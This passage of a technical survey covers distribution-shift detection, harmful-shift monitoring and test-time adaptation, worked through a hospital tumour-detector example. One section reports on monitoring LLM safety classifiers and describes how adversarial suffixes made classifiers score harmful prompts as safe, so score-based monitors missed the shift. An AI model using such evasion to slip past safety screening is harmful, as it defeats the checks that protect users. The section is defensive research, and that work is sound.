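The benchmark also included a clear case of a good ranking with the wrong threshold. Under the hardest shift, ensembles of neural networks still tended to give wider intervals where their errors were larger (median correlation 0.65), but only 60% of the intervals contained the true value because they were too narrow overall. Labelled data from the new conditions might be enough to rescale them. Rescaling couldn't fix the intervals from tree-based models, which stayed in place as the true values moved away because these models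 predict a constant beyond the range of their training data.

Choosing settings on data from before the shift didn't prepare the models for the hardest shift. The correlation between improvements on held-out training data and improvements under shift was 0.40 for the intermediate shift and 0.04 for the hardest.

*ShiftBench* tests whether a classifier's positive predictions are reliable enough in each subgroup of a new population. Each method must either certify a subgroup or abstain. Across 38 real datasets and nine methods, it recorded no false certificates in 19,600 trials at the boundary, where certifying by mistake is easiest, though a method that rarely certifies anything could do equally well. According to *ShiftBench*, weighted conformal prediction may certify too readily if developers use its lower bound directly as the certification test.

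### How the metric can change the winner

Suppose two scores rank the same ten answers, two of which are wrong. Score A ranks the wrong answers 1st and 10th, and score B ranks them 4th and 6th.

| Measure | Score A | Score B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.303 | 0.174 | B |
| The same area, with each risk multiplied by its coverage | 0.110 | 0.120 | A |
| Chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one | 50% | 44% | A |
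| Selective risk at 30% coverage | 33% | 0% | B |
| Selective risk at 90% coverage | 11% | 22% | A |

The area under the risk-coverage curve heavily weights the top of the ranking, because the first answer counts again at every higher coverage and makes up a large share of the answers at low coverage. Multiplying each risk by its coverage before computing the area removes this emphasis. A hospital that needs to answer 90% of patches should choose a score by comparing risks at 90% coverage rather than by using either area.

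The ordinary area also improves with a model's accuracy, even when its rejection is no better. A model that is right 96% of the time and rejects at random has an area of 0.04, while one that is right 70% of the time and ranks its answers perfectly has an area of 0.05 and so looks worse. Subtracting the area each model would have with a perfect ranking leaves 0.039 for the first and zero for the second, which reverses the order. This corrected measure equals the selective-classification gap averaged over all coverages.

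In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, the best score also depended on the coverage range. When the test set included unknown classes, the margin was best at coverages up to 10%, and the nearest-neighbour score was best over the full range.

None of these measures tests whether the old threshold still works. If a shift adds 0.1 to every confidence score, the ranking and all of these measures stay the same, but a fixed threshold will accept more answers.

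### What a fixed set of shifts cannot show

The best method depends on which shifts a benchmark includes. Lawal and colleagues found that no method had the best intervals on more than two of their seven datasets. Under the hardest shift, intervals from methods based on Gaussian processes contained the true value most often on average, but these methods did worst on data from an air-quality sensor when the season changed from autumn to winter. A different method could have done best on a benchmark with more sensors and fewer extrapolation tasks.

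The proportions in a mixed test set also affect the results, and they are usually arbitrary. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* adds only unknown classes to ImageNet in one test set, where they make up 26% of the images. In another, it also adds 950,000 corrupted images, which lowers the unknown classes' share to under 2%. This helps explain why rejecting by confidence gave an average risk of 13.1% at low coverage on the smaller set and 5.2% on the larger one. Neither share is an estimate of how often a deployed classifier would receive images of unknown objects.

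Results for one strength of shift may not apply to another. Liu and colleagues found that a stronger shift changed the amount of data needed for a certificate, although the relative difficulty of their settings stayed similar. Developers can test more strengths, but they still have to decide in advance what will change. Singh and colleagues knew to increase the noise, but a hospital may not know what its new scanner changes until it has patches from that scanner.

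## Experiments on detecting shift

A hospital can compare patches from a new scanner with its old ones before anyone has labelled the new ones. One strange patch is weak evidence of a shift. If 1% of the hospital's patches have always shown folded tissue, another folded patch is no sign of change, but twenty in a batch of 100 are. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction for robots in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, noting that a single odd input may be just a rare event, so any claim about the distribution needs several inputs.

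### Comparing two batches

Shift detectors usually reduce each image to a short list of numbers, such as a network's features or class probabilities, and then run a two-sample test. The test measures how unlikely a difference at least as large as the one between the old and new batches would be if both came from the same distribution.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares images in pairs. A similarity function $k$ gives 1 to two identical lists of features and nearly 0 to very different ones. The statistic is

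$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{mean } k(\text{old}, \text{old}') + \text{mean } k(\text{new}, \text{new}') - 2 \times \text{mean } k(\text{old}, \text{new}).$$

If the average similarity is 0.60 among old patches, 0.62 among new ones and 0.45 between the two batches, the statistic is 0.32. To find out whether that is large, the hospital pools all the patches, splits them at random into two batches, recalculates the statistic and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 0.32 or more, the test raises an alarm.

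The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one feature at a time. It finds the largest difference between the shares of old and new patches that fall below the same feature value. With 32 features and a Bonferroni correction, the test detects shift if at least one feature has a p-value below 5% divided by 32.

A third approach trains a domain classifier on half of each batch to tell old patches from new ones, then tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, its predictions are no better than guesses. Guessing would get 61 or more out of 100 right only 1.8% of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence of a shift. The classifier also shows which patches look most typical of the new data.

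The simplest test uses only the model's predicted labels. Here a tumour detector has labelled 200 patches from the old scanner and 100 from the new one. The numbers in brackets are the counts we would expect if it flagged the same share of both batches.

| | Predicted tumour | Predicted normal |
|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 40 (50) | 160 (150) |
| New scanner | 35 (25) | 65 (75) |

The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

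$$\frac{10^2}{50} + \frac{10^2}{150} + \frac{10^2}{25} + \frac{10^2}{75} = 8.$$

With two classes, chance alone gives a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and 8 or more about 0.5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm.

Under pure label shift, the same counts can also be used to estimate the new class frequencies. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) calls this black-box shift estimation, because it uses only the model's predictions. Suppose the detector flags 85% of tumour patches and 10% of normal ones. If a fraction $t$ of patches contains tumour, it will flag a fraction $0.85t + 0.10(1-t)$. The old scanner's flag rate of 20% then implies that 13% of its patches contain tumour, and the new scanner's 35% implies 33%. The method works even if the detector is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as it flags tumour and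 normal patches at different rates. With more classes, the confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each label to each true class, must be invertible.

### Detectors for a stream

These tests assume that the hospital fixes the batch size in advance and tests once. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated continuous testing instead. The error rate of a standard bound stayed within its 10% limit when they checked once, but soon exceeded it when they rechecked after every case.

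A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test is designed for a stream. It adds up how far each observation $x_t$ exceeds its usual level $\mu$ plus an allowance $a$, and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - a).$$

Suppose the detector normally flags 20 of every 100 patches, the allowance is 5 and the alarm level is 10. If it flags 18, 28, 27, 29 and 28 patches in five successive batches, the total goes 0, 3, 5, 9, 12, and the alarm sounds after the fifth. About 2% of ordinary batches would have 29 or more flagged patches, so even the batch with 29 is only mildly surprising by itself, but several such batches in a row are much stronger evidence of a shift.

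Luo and colleagues' detector combines a stream test with a classifier. A small network repeatedly predicts which of two inputs is more recent, and retrains as data arrives. Without a shift, it is right half the time. A score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.46 after each correct prediction and by 0.54 after each wrong one. If the alarm is set to go off at a score of 100, the chance that it ever does so without a shift is at most 1%, by the same betting argument as for confidence sequences. In tests on a simulated taxiing aircraft and a real free-floating robot, the detector raised an alarm before any failure, up to eleven times sooner than an earlier method.

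They also explain that no such detector can guarantee a short delay, because the shift may be arbitrarily small. With their multipliers, a network that guesses right 80% of the time should raise the alarm after about 26 inputs. One that is right 60% of the time tends to lose more than it gains, so it may never raise the alarm.

### How much data detection takes

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared the main batch tests on two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating and moving images, removing examples of one class, and combining these changes. The table shows how often some of the tests detected the shifts at a 5% significance level.

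| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Chi-squared test on predicted labels | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |

Running a separate KS test on each class probability from the deployed classifier worked best overall. Any existing classifier that outputs probabilities can therefore be used as a shift detector. Keeping only the predicted labels discards much of this information, which probably explains the weak results in the last row. The domain classifier needs more data because it has to learn the difference between the domains before it can test for it.

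Detection depended heavily on the size of the shift, which averages don't show. With 20 images, the KS tests detected large shifts 54% of the time, but they needed 10,000 images to detect small shifts at that rate. They also did poorly when a shift altered only a tenth of the images, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers in that case.

Some of the shifts that the tests detected were harmless. In one experiment, a classifier trained on photographs of objects taken from one side was given photographs taken from the other side. The tests detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests even detected a shift, also harmless, between the official training and test sets of MNIST, where the sixes have slightly different shapes.

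Rabanser and colleagues suggest judging whether a shift is harmful by labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data and checking the deployed model's accuracy on them. This takes far fewer labels than checking every image. But these are the most unusual images, so the result could exaggerate the average harm.

### Tracking harm with labels

The size of a change in the inputs does not reliably indicate how much it will harm a classifier's performance. Ginsberg (2023) gives two examples in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*. Blacking out the corners of handwritten digit images is an obvious change, but a classifier stayed nearly 100% accurate because the digits are in the middle. In a heart disease dataset, the distributions of nine patient variables looked similar across two groups of hospitals,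 yet a classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than random guessing.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that tests that ignore performance can lead to needless retraining. But there is also a case for monitoring inputs directly. Luo and colleagues point out that a bolt can loosen for a long time and stay serviceable until it suddenly falls out, and a monitor that measures only performance would not detect the loosening before then.

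Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the error rate itself. Their test calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate from old labelled data, and a lower bound from new labelled cases that it updates as they come in. It raises an alarm when

$$\text{lower bound on new error rate} > \text{upper bound on old error rate} + \text{tolerance}.$$

The second bound is a confidence sequence, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit $\delta$, no matter how often the hospital checks. The guarantee covers any kind of shift, including concept shift and gradual drift.

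In one simulation with 1,000 old cases, the upper bound on the old error rate was about 2.5 points above the observed rate, and the tolerance was 5 points. If a tumour detector's observed old error rate was 5%, the lower bound on its new error rate would have to pass 12.5% to trigger an alarm. A rise to 12% would exceed the tolerance but would probably never trigger an alarm, however many new cases the hospital labelled.

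Under drift, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which can delay detection. If the rate is 5% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 10,000 cases to reach 12.5%. Starting a new test at every case avoids this delay but weakens the guarantee against false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a result that the average time to a false alarm is then at least $1/\delta$ cases. This lower bound is only 20 cases for $\delta = 5\%$, and raising it to 10,000 cases would require $\delta = 0.01\%$.

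They also tested whether altering images in several ways increased a digit classifier's error by 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits consistently did so, although this looks like the mildest change to a person. They tested another model, which outputs prediction sets, on photographs with three levels of artificial fog, and only the thickest fog consistently harmed its prediction sets.

### Tracking harm without labels

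Labels often arrive too late for this method, or never. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace them with a second model that predicts the first model's error from the input. Because the second model is usually inaccurate, they only check whether its predictions exceed a threshold, which they choose using old labelled data so that most cases above it have large errors. In the version they mainly tested, the alarm sounds when the share of cases above the threshold rises by more than sampling error can explain.

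The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that cases where the second model wrongly predicts a large error do not become more common. A shift towards inputs that look difficult but are easy for the first model would violate this assumption.

On four datasets with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues scored each method against its own definition of harm, so these results are not strictly comparable. When they used the true errors, 2,971 of 7,273 shifts increased the share of large errors enough to trigger an alarm, but only 1,218 increased the average error enough to do so.

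Results were weaker on natural shifts. The researchers trained a model for each US state to predict whether people earned over $50,000, then applied each model to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, compared with 1% for the simpler version. It detected them about 430 cases after they began, on average, and 2% of its alarms were false.

### Detectron's disagreement test

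Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan take a different approach in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022). Their method, Detectron, turns Rejectron's search for disagreement into a test for the whole population. Ginsberg describes one run with 50 unlabelled images:

1. Take 50 fresh images from the old distribution. Train five new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the training data but disagree with it on these images.
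2. Count the images on which they disagree. Repeat this 100 times with different images, and set a threshold that only 5% of the counts reach.
3. Do the same with 50 images from the new distribution, and raise an alarm if the count passes the threshold.

As with Rejectron, easy disagreement means that the training data are consistent with several answers, so the deployed model may have learned the wrong one, but the test can't show that it has.

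The amount of training also matters. Flexible networks eventually learn to disagree on every image, old or new, and the test then has no power. Ginsberg found that training on ten small batches was enough to distinguish old data from new almost perfectly.

Detectron needs the original training data and must train new classifiers each time it runs. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method that avoids both. D3M learns a probability distribution over the last layer of the network, draws many alternative predictions from it, and measures how much they disagree with the main prediction. The table shows how often each method detected the move to the unseen hospital in Camelyon17, where the standard network is known to become less accurate.

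| Method | 10 patches | 20 patches | 50 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the classifier's outputs | 16% | 38% | 87% |
| MMD with learned features | 42% | 62% | 69% |
| Domain classifier | 11% | 59% | 59% |
| Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The comparison may favour D3M, because its false alarm limit was 10% and Detectron's may have been 5%. On another dataset, the figure given for Detectron matches the one Ginsberg reported with a 5% limit. D3M's results on the heart disease data also varied widely between runs. With 20 patients, its detection rate averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

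Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records to test whether these methods ignore harmless shifts, which Camelyon17 can't show. Their model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. When they trained it on records from before 2018 and applied it to later ones, its performance hardly changed and D3M seldom raised an alarm. They also trained it on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to data that included older patients. Performance clearly fell, and D3M and the other methods detected the change.

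### Monitoring safety classifiers

Companies that run language models often use a safety classifier to screen prompts for harmful content. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested shift detection on four of these classifiers. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor applied a KS test to the classifier's most recent scores, with an alarm threshold set using 50 streams without a shift. There were 800 runs, covering every combination of the four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds.

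The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run. Leong counted an alarm as a detection only if it came after the shift began and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. Both conditions held in 694 runs (86.8%). The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, not missed shifts. With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The next table shows the delay for each combination of classifier and shift, averaged over both window lengths.

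| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Known jailbreak prompts | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 23.5 | 36.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 42.4 | 27.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 27.6 | 27.7 |

Adversarial suffixes are strings optimized to make a classifier, here DeBERTa, score a harmful prompt as safe. They were the slowest shift to detect for DeBERTa but among the fastest for Llama Guard, so the detection delay on one classifier may be a poor guide to the delay on another.

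These runs measure changes in the scores, not losses of accuracy. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the earlier ones were not, so even a classifier that labelled every prompt correctly would have triggered the alarm. In a fifth of the runs, the shifted prompts were long texts with a harmful passage inside. The software cut each text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in two thirds of them, but the monitor still raised alarms.

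False alarm rates ranged from 2% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. The control streams overlapped with the ones used to set the thresholds, so rates on new traffic could be higher. When Leong gave DeBERTa a more varied mix of harmless prompts, including code and creative writing, its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on that mix lowered the rate to 2.6%.

A betting-style test kept false alarms at or below 1% for all four classifiers without separate thresholds, but it was less sensitive. In one experiment, harmful prompts gradually rose to 20% of the traffic. For Llama Guard, the betting test detected 13% of these shifts, while the KS test detected 97%.

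CUSUM looked better than the KS test at detecting small, lasting changes. In a simulation with DeBERTa, CUSUM detected the shift after about 930 prompts when shifted prompts made up 4% of the traffic, while the KS test needed them to make up 20%. But in two runs on varied harmless traffic, CUSUM's false alarm rate rose to 100% in one and hardly changed in the other, and Leong could not explain the difference.

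### Abstaining after the alarm

Leong also tested whether an alarm could trigger a useful form of abstention. The system builds a prediction set for each prompt and abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. After an alarm, it reweights its calibration cases to resemble the new prompts. The goal is for 90% of sets to contain the correct label. The table shows the actual share for paraphrased harmful prompts.

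| Classifier | Before the shift | After it, without reweighting | After it, with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting made almost no difference for three of the four classifiers. The weights come from a domain classifier, which could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly because each prompt had hundreds or thousands of features. It scored every calibration case as nothing like the new data, so all of them got the same minimum weight, which has the same effect as no reweighting. Equal weights also give the highest possible effective sample size, 300 out of 300, so the usual warning sign, a few cases carrying most of the weight, was absent.

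On jailbreak prompts, compressing the features to 32 numbers raised the share of sets containing the correct label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test compression on the other shifts or measure how often the system abstained. The system could have reached these figures by putting both labels in most of its sets, which would send most prompts to the fallback.

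The test was also hard for this method because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the shifted ones were harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs. Reweighting can correct for covariate shift, but harmless examples contain no direct evidence of how the classifier scores harmful ones.

### Shifts that raise no alarm

A shift detector can only detect changes in the numbers it monitors. If a new stain makes the tumour detector miss ten more tumours and flag ten more normal patches, the predicted-label counts stay the same and the chi-squared statistic doesn't change. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any method that reduces images to a few numbers can miss some shifts, but they expect such cases to be very rare unless somebody creates them on purpose.

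A separate test in Leong's study used 22 adversarial suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa. With these suffixes added, DeBERTa gave most of the harmful prompts the same low scores as harmless ones, so the monitor on its scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard gave most of the same prompts high scores, but its monitor still detected the shift in only 14 of 40 runs.

Concept shift can escape every detector that works without labels, just as it escapes Rejectron.

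### Why an alarm does not determine the response

In the chi-squared example, the detector flagged 20% of the old patches and 35% of the new ones. Its error rate on the old patches was about 11%. At least three changes would produce the same statistic:

| What changed | New error rate | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours rose from 13% to 33% of patches | 12% | Keep using the detector |
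| A darker stain raised false positives on normal tissue from 10% to 27% | 26% | Adapt the model to the stain |
| A fifth of patches show a harmless tissue absent from training, and the detector flags 95% of them | 28% | Abstain on that tissue |

The wrong response can make matters worse. If the stain caused the shift but the hospital corrects for label shift, it will conclude that tumours have become more common and raise the tumour probability of every patch, including normal ones that the detector already flags by mistake. If tumours really have become more common, abstaining on everything that looks new would send many correctly labelled patches to the pathologists.

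Nguyen and colleagues regard this openness as an advantage of monitoring over automatic adaptation, because the staff can still choose between retraining, a closer audit and adapting the model. A controller that makes this choice automatically needs more information than the alarm provides, and a few labels would help. Among 50 labelled patches from the new scanner, the hospital should expect about 6 errors in the first case and 13 or 14 in the other two. To tell the stain from the unfamiliar tissue, a pathologist would have to look at which patches the detector got wrong.

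## Experiments on adapting the model and deciding when to

Suppose an alarm has sounded because the tumour detector's new patches have a darker stain, and nobody has labelled any of them. The hospital can still adjust the detector using test-time adaptation. The best-known method, Tent, updates a deployed network to make its predictions on new inputs more confident.

### How Tent works

Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which put each internal feature on a common scale. Such a layer subtracts the feature's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

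$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, change only these layers. For each batch of test inputs, Tent does the following:

1. It replaces the training values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with values calculated from the batch.
2. It predicts a label for every input.
3. It adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly to lower the average entropy of those predictions, which affects the next batch.

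Entropy, $-\sum_y p_y \log p_y$, is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

The table shows error rates on small photographs with severe digital corruption (CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C) and on digits from handwriting (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN).

| Test | No adaptation | Step 1 only | Tent |
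|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| House numbers to handwriting | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Handwriting to house numbers | 71.3% | not given | 79.8% |

On the corrupted photographs, more than 80% of the improvement comes from step 1, which doesn't use the network's confidence. These networks adapted to the whole test set before answering. On a corrupted version of ImageNet, where networks adapted as images arrived, the error rate was 49.9% with step 1 alone and 44.0% with Tent. In the last row of the table, the network started wrong on most of the house numbers, and Tent made it worse.

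### How adaptation can reinforce a wrong answer

Suppose Tent can change only one parameter of the tumour detector, and this parameter multiplies the odds of tumour by the same factor for every patch. Here are two batches of three patches, and all six patches contain tumour.

| Batch | Tumour probabilities before | After | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 80%, 80%, 40% | 92%, 92%, 67% | 0.56 to 0.39 |
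| Mostly wrong | 20%, 20%, 60% | 8%, 8%, 33% | 0.56 to 0.39 |

In the first batch, tripling the odds lowers the entropy and corrects the third patch. In the second, dividing the odds by three lowers the entropy just as much, but it makes the model more confident in two wrong answers and makes the only right answer wrong. Tent can't distinguish these cases because it has no labels.

Real networks have many more parameters, and they don't always follow the majority in this way. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) removed every image that a network had initially classified correctly, and minimizing entropy still worked about as well on the rest. At first, adaptation pulls the images' features into clusters close to those of the training classes, which can correct mistakes. If it continues long enough, the clusters drift away from the training data and accuracy falls. A shift can also merge the clusters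 of different classes before adaptation starts. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) found this in medical images, where adaptation then reinforced the wrong groupings.

How much Tent helps also depends on how poorly the model performed before adaptation. On CIFAR-10-C, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found the largest gains under the noisiest and most severe corruptions. When predictions were already accurate and confident, Tent had little to improve, and its updates could overshoot.

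### What adaptation does to a rejection rule

Before adaptation, the rule "answer when confidence is at least 90%" would have rejected all six patches in the example. After adaptation, it would accept two from each batch, and the model's answers for both accepted patches in the second batch would be wrong.

Experiments show the same inflation of confidence. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on photographs with added noise. Calibration error tripled and kept rising as the updates continued, even though the noise didn't change.

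Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, separated this effect from any change in the predicted labels. They applied four adaptation methods to CLIP and examined only the images whose predicted label stayed the same, which made up 61–90% of a difficult set of photographs. Accuracy on these images could not change, but average confidence rose by 9–30 percentage points and calibration error by 9–20 points.

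Their repair keeps the adapted labels and raises the temperature of any prediction that adaptation made sharper until its entropy returns to its original value. In the example, confidence would return to 80%, 80% and 60% in both batches. The third patch of the first batch would keep its corrected label, and the 90% rule would again reject everything. The repair needs no labeled data, and on average it left less calibration error than the alternatives they tested. However, it relies on the original model's uncertainty, which may be wrong after a shift. In the second batch, the detector would still assign 80% confidence to two wrong answers.

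*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used another temperature-based correction to cut calibration error from 11.9% to 5.4% on variants of ImageNet. These figures don't show whether the adjusted confidence scores are lower for wrong predictions than for right ones.

Some evidence suggests that long adaptation badly damages the ranking of predictions by confidence. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) ran Tent for 50 rounds on CIFAR-10-C. The adapted model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.58, not far above chance. Using the change in the model's confidence in its original label since before adaptation gave an AUROC of 0.89. Confidence in wrong labels had mostly fallen, probably because the right ones dominated the updates. So a hospital that adapts its detector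 should keep a copy of the old one, which takes few resources and may provide a much better risk score. Fifty rounds is a lot, though, and a shorter run might do less damage.

Some tasks provide little useful information for adaptation. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured how well a small vision-language model's confidence predicted whether its answers to multiple-choice questions were right. The AUROC was 0.68 with clean images and 0.59 with noisy ones. On all 168 questions that the model got wrong only because of the noise, it scored a wrong option higher than the right one, by 0.26 on average, so making it more confident would reinforce the error. Option A on one question is also unrelated to option A on the next, so a batch of questions lacks the kind of common features that a batch of tumour patches can reveal.

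### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

If adaptation can fail without visible signs, the hospital needs a way to detect the failure. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to a model that changes with every batch. They track the average error rate across the sequence of models and compare it with the original model's error rate on old data.

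Since the new cases have no labels, the monitor flags every answer whose confidence is below a threshold. Some flagged answers are right, so the share of flags overstates the errors. The monitor corrects for this using old labelled cases:

$$\text{new error rate} \ \ge \ \text{share flagged now} - \text{share of old cases flagged but right}.$$

Suppose the monitor flagged a correct answer in 8% of old cases and now flags 35% of all answers. At least 27% of the new answers should then be wrong. If the upper bound on the old error rate is 16% and the tolerance is 5 points, the limit is 21%. Since 27% exceeds that limit, the alarm sounds once there are enough cases to rule out sampling error.

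The inequality holds as long as any increase in flags on correct answers is no larger than the share of errors that the monitor misses. Checking this requires labels from the new data.

Tent also raises the model's confidence over time, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer answers. After each update, Schirmer and colleagues therefore run the adapted model on 1,000 old labelled cases and choose the threshold again.

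The experiments covered four adaptation methods, with the chance of a false alarm limited to 20%. Under severe noise on ImageNet, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 batches for every method. It raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet images or on satellite photographs for which the error rate rose slowly but stayed within the tolerance. When the noise increased gradually, Tent delayed the error rate's rise above the tolerance, and the monitor raised the alarm only a little later than a version with access to the labels.

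The monitor also detected a complete collapse. When the learning rate was set far too high, Tent soon made the network give every image the same label, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. It could have missed the collapse, because it relies on the confidence of the model that is failing. It did fail for methods that adapt only a network's last layer, where confidence varied too little between images to separate right answers from wrong ones. For those methods, measuring each image's distance from the nearest class average worked better.

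### Certifying an update before using it

An alarm of this kind comes after the harm has begun, and it doesn't show whether the original model would have done better. Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, instead calculate an upper bound on the change in error rate from the current model to the updated one. The hospital uses the update only if this bound is below zero, and otherwise keeps the current model.

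They compare two bounds. Suppose an update lowers the error rate on dark-stained patches by 20 points and raises it on pale ones by 10. The update then raises the overall error rate by 4 points at the old hospital, where 20% of patches are dark, and lowers it by 14 points at the new hospital, where 80% are dark.

The radial certificate uses only the size of the shift. Moving 60% of the traffic between two groups that differ by 30 points can change the result by 18 points in either direction, so the radial bound is $4 + 18 = 22$ points of extra error. The directional certificate also uses the direction of the shift, which was towards dark patches, so its bound is $4 - 18 = -14$ points. Both certificates also add a margin for sampling error. The radial bound can't fall below the result on the old data, so the radial certificate can't approve an update that only helps after the shift.

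In a simulation built on this principle, the update raised the loss by 0.576 on the old distribution and lowered it by the same amount on the new one. The directional certificate accepted the update in all 1,000 repetitions, and the radial one in none. Neither accepted a harmful update used as a control. But with eight kinds of input and 10,000 cases in each sample, the directional certificate rejected an update that would have lowered the loss by 0.098, because its bound was slightly above zero.

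On Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest at a location, the certificate rejected every update. Rejecting them avoided error rate increases of up to 2.75 percentage points in the planned tests. A rule that never adapts would have done equally well, so the result shows that the certificate is conservative but doesn't show that it can identify good updates on real data. Labelling 10,000 cases from the new region identified some improvements, all below one percentage point.

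The certificate doesn't yet work for Tent. Ariq and colleagues tried it on corrupted images by sorting the network's features into 32 groups, but the bound included an allowance of 45.9 points for differences within the groups, and the certificate rejected every update. They present this as a limitation, not a test of their theorems.

Both certificates must also assume or check how far the labelling rule has changed. The check can require fairly few labels, because labels matter only where the two models disagree. In one simulation, the models disagreed on 1% of new inputs. Screening about 200,000 unlabelled inputs and labelling 2,000 from that region reduced the margin of error there from 58 to 3 points.

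### When retraining is worth its cost

With enough labels the hospital can retrain the detector, but retraining takes staff time and the new version may have faults of its own. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, treats each training run as a delayed update of the model's beliefs, worth making when

$$P(\text{shift}) > \frac{\text{cost of retraining needlessly}}{\text{cost of keeping a stale model}}.$$

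In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and a stale model loses $500 a day. If a shift has certainly happened, retraining pays for itself after two days. If the stale model would otherwise stay in use for ten days, it would lose $5,000, so the hospital should retrain when the probability of a shift exceeds 20%. This assumes that retraining costs the same whether or not a shift has happened, and that it removes the whole loss.

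A detector's alarm does not supply that probability directly. Suppose a shift has a 1% chance of having happened, and the detector catches 90% of shifts with a 5% false alarm rate. After an alarm, the probability of a shift is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} = 15\%,$$

which isn't enough to retrain. If the hospital has just replaced its scanner and the prior chance is 10%, the same alarm raises the probability to 67%. Katz recommends adjusting the prior around known events like this. The article gives business examples but no experiment comparing the rule with others.

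### Forecasting how models will age

Katz's rule handles one decision at a time, but retraining today also affects whether it will be worth retraining next month. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, minimize the total cost over a series of periods:

$$\text{total cost} = \alpha \times \text{number of retrainings} + \text{sum of the error rates in each period}.$$

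With $\alpha = 0.1$, one retraining costs as much as getting 10% of a period's cases wrong.

UPF forecasts the error rate that a model trained in one period will have in any later one, including models that don't exist yet. There are usually few past models to learn from, so it uses a simple linear regression on the training and evaluation dates, the gap between them and a summary of the shift. It then simulates the total cost of retraining now and of waiting, and chooses the option whose cost has the lower 95th percentile, to guard against bad forecasts.

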